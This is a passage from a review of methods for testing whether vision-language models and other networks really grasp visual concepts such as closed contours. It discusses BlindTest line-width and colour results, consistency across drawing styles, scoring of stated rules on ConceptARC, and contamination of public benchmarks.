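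The search for directions can also make a network appear to follow a rule that it does not calculate, if there is enough freedom in choosing the translation. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which a system calculates b₁ and then obtains *c* directly from all four inputs, without ever comparing a₃ with a₄ separately. Checking whether b₁ and *c* are equal always gives the correct value of b₂. A translation that includes this check therefore makes b₂ appear to be present in a system that has no separate part for it, because the translation does part of the calculation attributed to the system.

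Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have criticised their search method as too flexible when misused. They followed recommended practice in choosing where to apply it and ran a control experiment. The test with the "same" and "different" directions is less open to this criticism because it only adds a fixed direction, and because adding the direction that already applied, as a control, had little effect.

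The images also limit what an intervention can show. If no pair includes reflections, for example, a successful intervention does not show whether the network treats mirror images as "same". Internal analysis can establish that a network uses an intermediate result, but test images are still needed to determine exactly what that result represents.

The closed-contour images would suit such an experiment well, because each open image has an almost identical closed partner. Researchers could copy the network's activations for the area around the gap in an open image into its activations for the closed partner, and find the layer at which this changes the answer. They could then look for a direction in the activations that changes the answer from "closed" to "open" for thin black lines, and add it to the activations for thick or white ones. If the answer changed there too, the later layers could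 still use information about closure in the new style, and the earlier layers had probably failed to supply it.

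## Tests of general-purpose vision-language models

A vision-language model gives written answers to questions about images. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, a small network called the projection layer converts them into a form a language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. Researchers can show such a model a drawing and ask whether the contour is closed, without fine-tuning it first.

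The companies that build these models mostly don't disclose their training images. Funke and colleagues knew that every line in their fine-tuning images was thin and black, but nobody outside the company that built a commercial model can show that its training data lacks thick or dashed lines. The data very probably includes them. If so, a test with such lines measures whether the model's answers stay the same when only the drawing style changes, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether it generalises to new kinds of image.

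Unknown training data weakens a pass more than a failure. Let *q* be the probability that a style was common enough in training for a cue to work on it. Then

P(pass | cue) = q · P(pass | cue, familiar style) + (1 − q) · P(pass | cue, unfamiliar style).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two probabilities on the right are 0.95 and 0.10, and that a model that uses the concept passes with probability 0.95. If the style is certainly unfamiliar (q = 0), a pass favours the concept by 9.5 to 1 and a failure favours the cue by 18 to 1. With q = 0.8, P(pass | cue) rises from 0.10 to 0.78, and these ratios fall to about 1.2 to 1 and 4.4 to 1.

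### Measuring agreement between styles

Mean accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change. If a model gets 75% of yes-or-no questions right with thin lines and 75% with thick ones, it may have failed on the same images both times, or on entirely different ones, in which case half of its answers changed. It is better to draw each image in both styles and count how often the answers agree.

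*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) defines the *consistency rate* as the expected agreement across variations of one diagram. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered this rate, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, raised it. The variations changed the geometry of the diagrams, so the result doesn't directly concern line style.

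High agreement between a model's answers across drawing styles doesn't show that it has learned the concept, since a model that answers "5" to every question agrees with itself perfectly. Low agreement can also be due to chance, because these models often choose their words partly at random. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, ran three models three times each on the same 48 puzzles. Each model was either right in all three runs or wrong in all three on 52% to 81% of the puzzles, depending on the model. A new drawing style therefore matters only if it changes more answers than repeating the same question does.

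### Line width and colour in 2024

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of seven simple tasks such as counting the crossings of two lines. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now at least two years old. The models averaged 58% accuracy, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 78%. The researchers expected people to score 100% but did not test this.

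One task was to count nested squares in images that contained two to five of them. The table gives the accuracy at each line width, measured with 40 images and two wordings of the question per width.

| Line width | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 58.75% | 86.25% | 61.25% | 90.00% |
| 4 pixels | 56.25% | 85.00% | 67.50% | 91.25% |
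| 6 pixels | 52.50% | 90.00% | 66.25% | 95.00% |

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues point out that GPT-4o did worse as the lines thickened and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better. Each score is based on 80 answers, so the standard error for GPT-4o is at least 5.5 percentage points, and its decline could easily be chance. The squares were also in new random positions at each width, so readers cannot check whether a model changed its answer when only the line width changed.

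The line-crossing task used 1,800 images, half with lines 0.5% of the image's width and half with lines 1% of it. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 45.2% on the thinner lines and 41.6% on the thicker ones. Guessing would give 33%, so the model could barely do the task at either width, and the small difference between its scores is weak evidence about whether its method depends on line width.

Colour had a clearer effect. The models had to decide whether two filled circles overlapped or touched, and the researchers tested two of the models with four colour pairs.

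| Colours of the circles | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Magenta and blue | 76.10% | 90.93% |
| Red and black | 86.91% | 96.72% |
| Yellow and green | 80.52% | 94.39% |
| Dark grey and light grey | 82.25% | 93.62% |

Changing the circles from magenta and blue to red and black removed almost half of GPT-4o's errors and nearly two-thirds of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, though Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues describe these effects as minimal. If each colour pair was tested on 768 images, as in the main set for this task, sampling error cannot explain the 11-point difference for GPT-4o. Its answers therefore depended partly on colour, which is irrelevant to whether circles touch. GPT-4o may have used colour as a cue, or red and black may merely have given better contrast where the circles meet.

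In BlindTest, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "5" for 99.7% of images with six to nine interlocking circles, but for only 11% of the equivalent images with pentagons. The researchers attribute this to the model's exposure in training to the Olympic logo, which has five rings. Because they knew this likely source of the bias, they could check for it by changing the shape, without access to the training data.

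### Information that the answer does not use

A vision-language model can answer wrongly even when its image encoder has captured the relevant detail. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the encoder features of two small open models, using several thousand labelled images for each task. The classifiers were at least 99.47% accurate at counting line crossings and judging whether circles touched. The models themselves counted line crossings correctly only 33% and 38% of the time.

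*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar gap for judging how far a textured surface slants. Simple regressions on a model's visual features explained 83% of the variation in physical slant and 99% of the variation in slant relative to the line of sight, yet the model's verbal judgements were poor. As in any test that reads information from a model's features, some of the gap may reflect the labelled examples used to train the classifiers and regressions. Still, a wrong answer is weaker evidence about perception in these models than in a network whose only output is "closed" or "open".

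### Changes of style in 2025 and 2026

Following a line is one of the simplest tasks that depend on continuity. *Where To Look?* (2026) gave a model one end of a tangled string and asked it to find the other. The strings were either all the same colour or all different colours, with the layout unchanged. The model did better with different colours. With one colour, it had trouble even with only two interwoven strings. Distinct colours allow a model to match the two ends without following the string between them, so the one-colour version is the better test of whether it can trace a path.

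*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether models could match two images of the same content after a geometric transformation such as rotation. All the models did best on photographs, fairly well on cartoons, and much worse on sketches and written characters. The paper takes this as evidence that they rely on familiar content instead of geometry. This is plausible, although sketches also contain less detail to compare, and people might find some of them harder too.

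*BareBones* (2026) compared full-colour images with silhouettes, which resemble an extreme form of binarisation. On one set, GPT-4.1's accuracy at naming what the image showed fell from 79.0% to 49.5%, or from 84.7% to 62.5% with more lenient scoring. Unlike the binarised contours, a silhouette loses every line inside the object. It also hides plumage, which often distinguishes similar birds. For 137 of the 200 species in a set of bird images, no model identified any silhouette correctly. The drop therefore reflects lost information as well as dependence on colour and texture.

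The paper also concludes that the failure is architectural, because open models with 1 billion to 26 billion weights all scored about 1% to 5% on silhouettes. That doesn't follow, because the models may have had similar training, and in the same-different experiments, changes in training alone turned failures into passes.

Larger changes of presentation also have large effects. *ComplexityWorld* (2026) drew the same 60 decision problems in three visual forms. For example, one map-colouring problem appeared as a map, a network of dots and lines, and a board showing which territories were neighbours. Models solved far fewer problems in all three forms than in their best single form. The forms differ in more than style, since a model has to find the neighbours on the map but can read them off the board.

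van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, separated reading from reasoning. They gave models the same question as text, as an image of the text, or as a mixture. The colour and resolution of the image affected performance even when the model had read the words correctly, but the font did not. A style change can thus alter an answer without making the image illegible.

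*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tested a recent model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 106 diagrams redrawn in four styles: with lines 1 pixel wide, with lines 8 pixels wide, rotated by 90 degrees, and at 60% resolution on a grey background. The style with thin lines also had smaller circles at the junctions, so both it and the grey-background style changed more than one property.

Nobody seems to have tested a current model on the fifteen closed-contour variants. BlindTest's line-width results are for 2024 models, and newer models may do much better.

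### Scoring the rule as well as the answer

Since these models can write, researchers can also ask them to state the rule behind an answer. Beger and colleagues did this with ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

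Beger and colleagues gave 480 puzzles to three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received the grids either as images or as text in which a number represented each colour. The researchers then classified each of the models' stated rules as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or incorrect. Four people independently classified a sample of the rules and agreed with each other 85% of the time on average.

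The table gives results for models that could also run Python code. The percentages of intended rules include puzzles where the final grid was wrong, and the percentages for text were calculated from the published breakdown.

| Model | Input | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 57% |
| o3 | Image | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Image | 6.9% | 14.4% |
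| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Image | 5.8% | 23.5% |

People, who saw the grids as images, got 73% of them right. o3 scored slightly higher when given the grids as text, but it stated an unintended or incorrect rule for 27% of the grids it got right. People did so for about 9% of their correct grids, counting only those whose rules the researchers could classify.

Some of the unintended rules are clear shortcuts. In one puzzle about "above and below", o3's rule depended on which colour had the larger number. The numbers were arbitrary labels for the colours, but in both examples the colour that mattered happened to have the larger number.

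With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Many of their errors came from misreading the size of the grid or the position of an object. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overestimate competence with text and underestimate it with images. However, the totals do not clearly show an overestimate for Claude Sonnet 4, which stated the intended rule about as often as it produced a correct text grid.

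The researchers found that the grid matched the model's stated rule in over 90% of cases for every model. The stated rule is evidence of the model's method, but several rules can produce the same grid, so the model may have used one and written down another. For closed contours, researchers could ask the model to point out the gap and check its answer against the drawing.

### Image size, wording and tools

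A model may not receive a drawing at its original size. BlindTest ran GPT-4o with a setting that let OpenAI's system choose between a low-resolution and a high-resolution mode. *Image Quality and the Reliability of Fabric-Density Measurement* (2026), which tested recent models including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, resized every photograph to 1,536 by 1,536 pixels. The same resizing would shrink a 4-pixel line to about 3 pixels if the original image were 2,000 pixels wide, and widen it to about 12 if the original were 500 pixels wide. Researchers who vary line width should therefore keep the image size constant and report the width relative to the image.

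The wording of the question can matter as much as the drawing. On BlindTest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.5% when asked whether the circles were overlapping and 95.2% when asked whether they were touching. The correct answers differ only when the circles meet at a single point, as they did in 48 of the 768 images (6.25%). If the model had given the same answer to both questions for every image, its two scores could have differed by at most 6.25 points, so some of the 8.7-point gap must come from changed answers on other images. Random variation between runs may have contributed.

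*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) asked for the colour of an object in eight ways. For three models, a reworded question gave the same result as the original 94% of the time on average. Another model, InternVL-26B, reported the colour in the image only 55% to 57% of the time with two of the wordings, but more than 76% of the time with the others. A test of drawing style should use several wordings and check that the effect of the style appears with each.

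Letting models use tools changes which abilities a test measures. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, models answered one counting question about drawings with arrows on the lines and a different one about the same drawings without arrows. When they reasoned in words, accuracy was 91% to 98% with arrows and 58% to 73% without. In two comparisons where they turned the drawing into code instead, accuracy was at least 98% both with and without arrows. Most of the errors without arrows therefore came from counting rather than from misreading the lines.

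Letting a model choose where to zoom can improve its counting but make the positions it marks less accurate. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) compared models that received a drawing in separate tiles with models that chose where to zoom. When Gemini 3.8 chose where to zoom, its count was within 10% of the truth on 85% of drawings, compared with 76% for tiles. But only 64% of the points it marked were close enough to an object, compared with 95% for tiles, apparently because it had to convert positions in the enlarged view back to the full drawing. A model that marks the gap in a contour in the wrong place may therefore have detected the gap but converted its position incorrectly.

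### Public tests and later training

Once a test is public, its images can enter the training data of later models. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues designed new tasks to avoid this, but they also published the programs that draw the images, so anyone can generate thousands more with the same line widths and colours. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025), for example, extended the line-crossing task from a maximum of two crossings to five, with 200 images for each number. If a company trains its models on such images, BlindTest becomes an in-distribution test for them, even if the training data doesn't include the original images.

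Testing a model on new images from the public program would show whether it had memorised pictures, but not whether it relied on a cue specific to that program. Beger and colleagues tested for a similar dependence in two public sets of text puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by replacing the numbers that usually represent colours with symbols such as "?" and "&". In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% and 80.8% to 63.2% and 67.1%. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to about 15%.

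Writing a puzzle in symbols does not change its rule, much as drawing a contour in white leaves it closed. The researchers suggest that training on such puzzles had fitted the model to the usual numbers. Rows of punctuation might also be harder for a language model to process for reasons unrelated to that training. Asking the model to copy a grid in each notation would help distinguish these explanations.

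ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so its puzzles may have appeared in models' training data. To address this, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles in *ConceptARC at Scale*. Each has ten test grids instead of three, so a rule that works by coincidence is more likely to fail on at least one. They tested recent open models with the grids given as text. The highest average accuracy was 63.5%, but even the best model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

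If a model had a 63.5% chance of solving each grid, independently of the others, it would solve all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. If it always solved either all ten grids in a puzzle or none, it would solve all ten in about 63.5% of the puzzles. The result lies between these extremes, which suggests that the models often used a rule that worked on some grids and failed on others.
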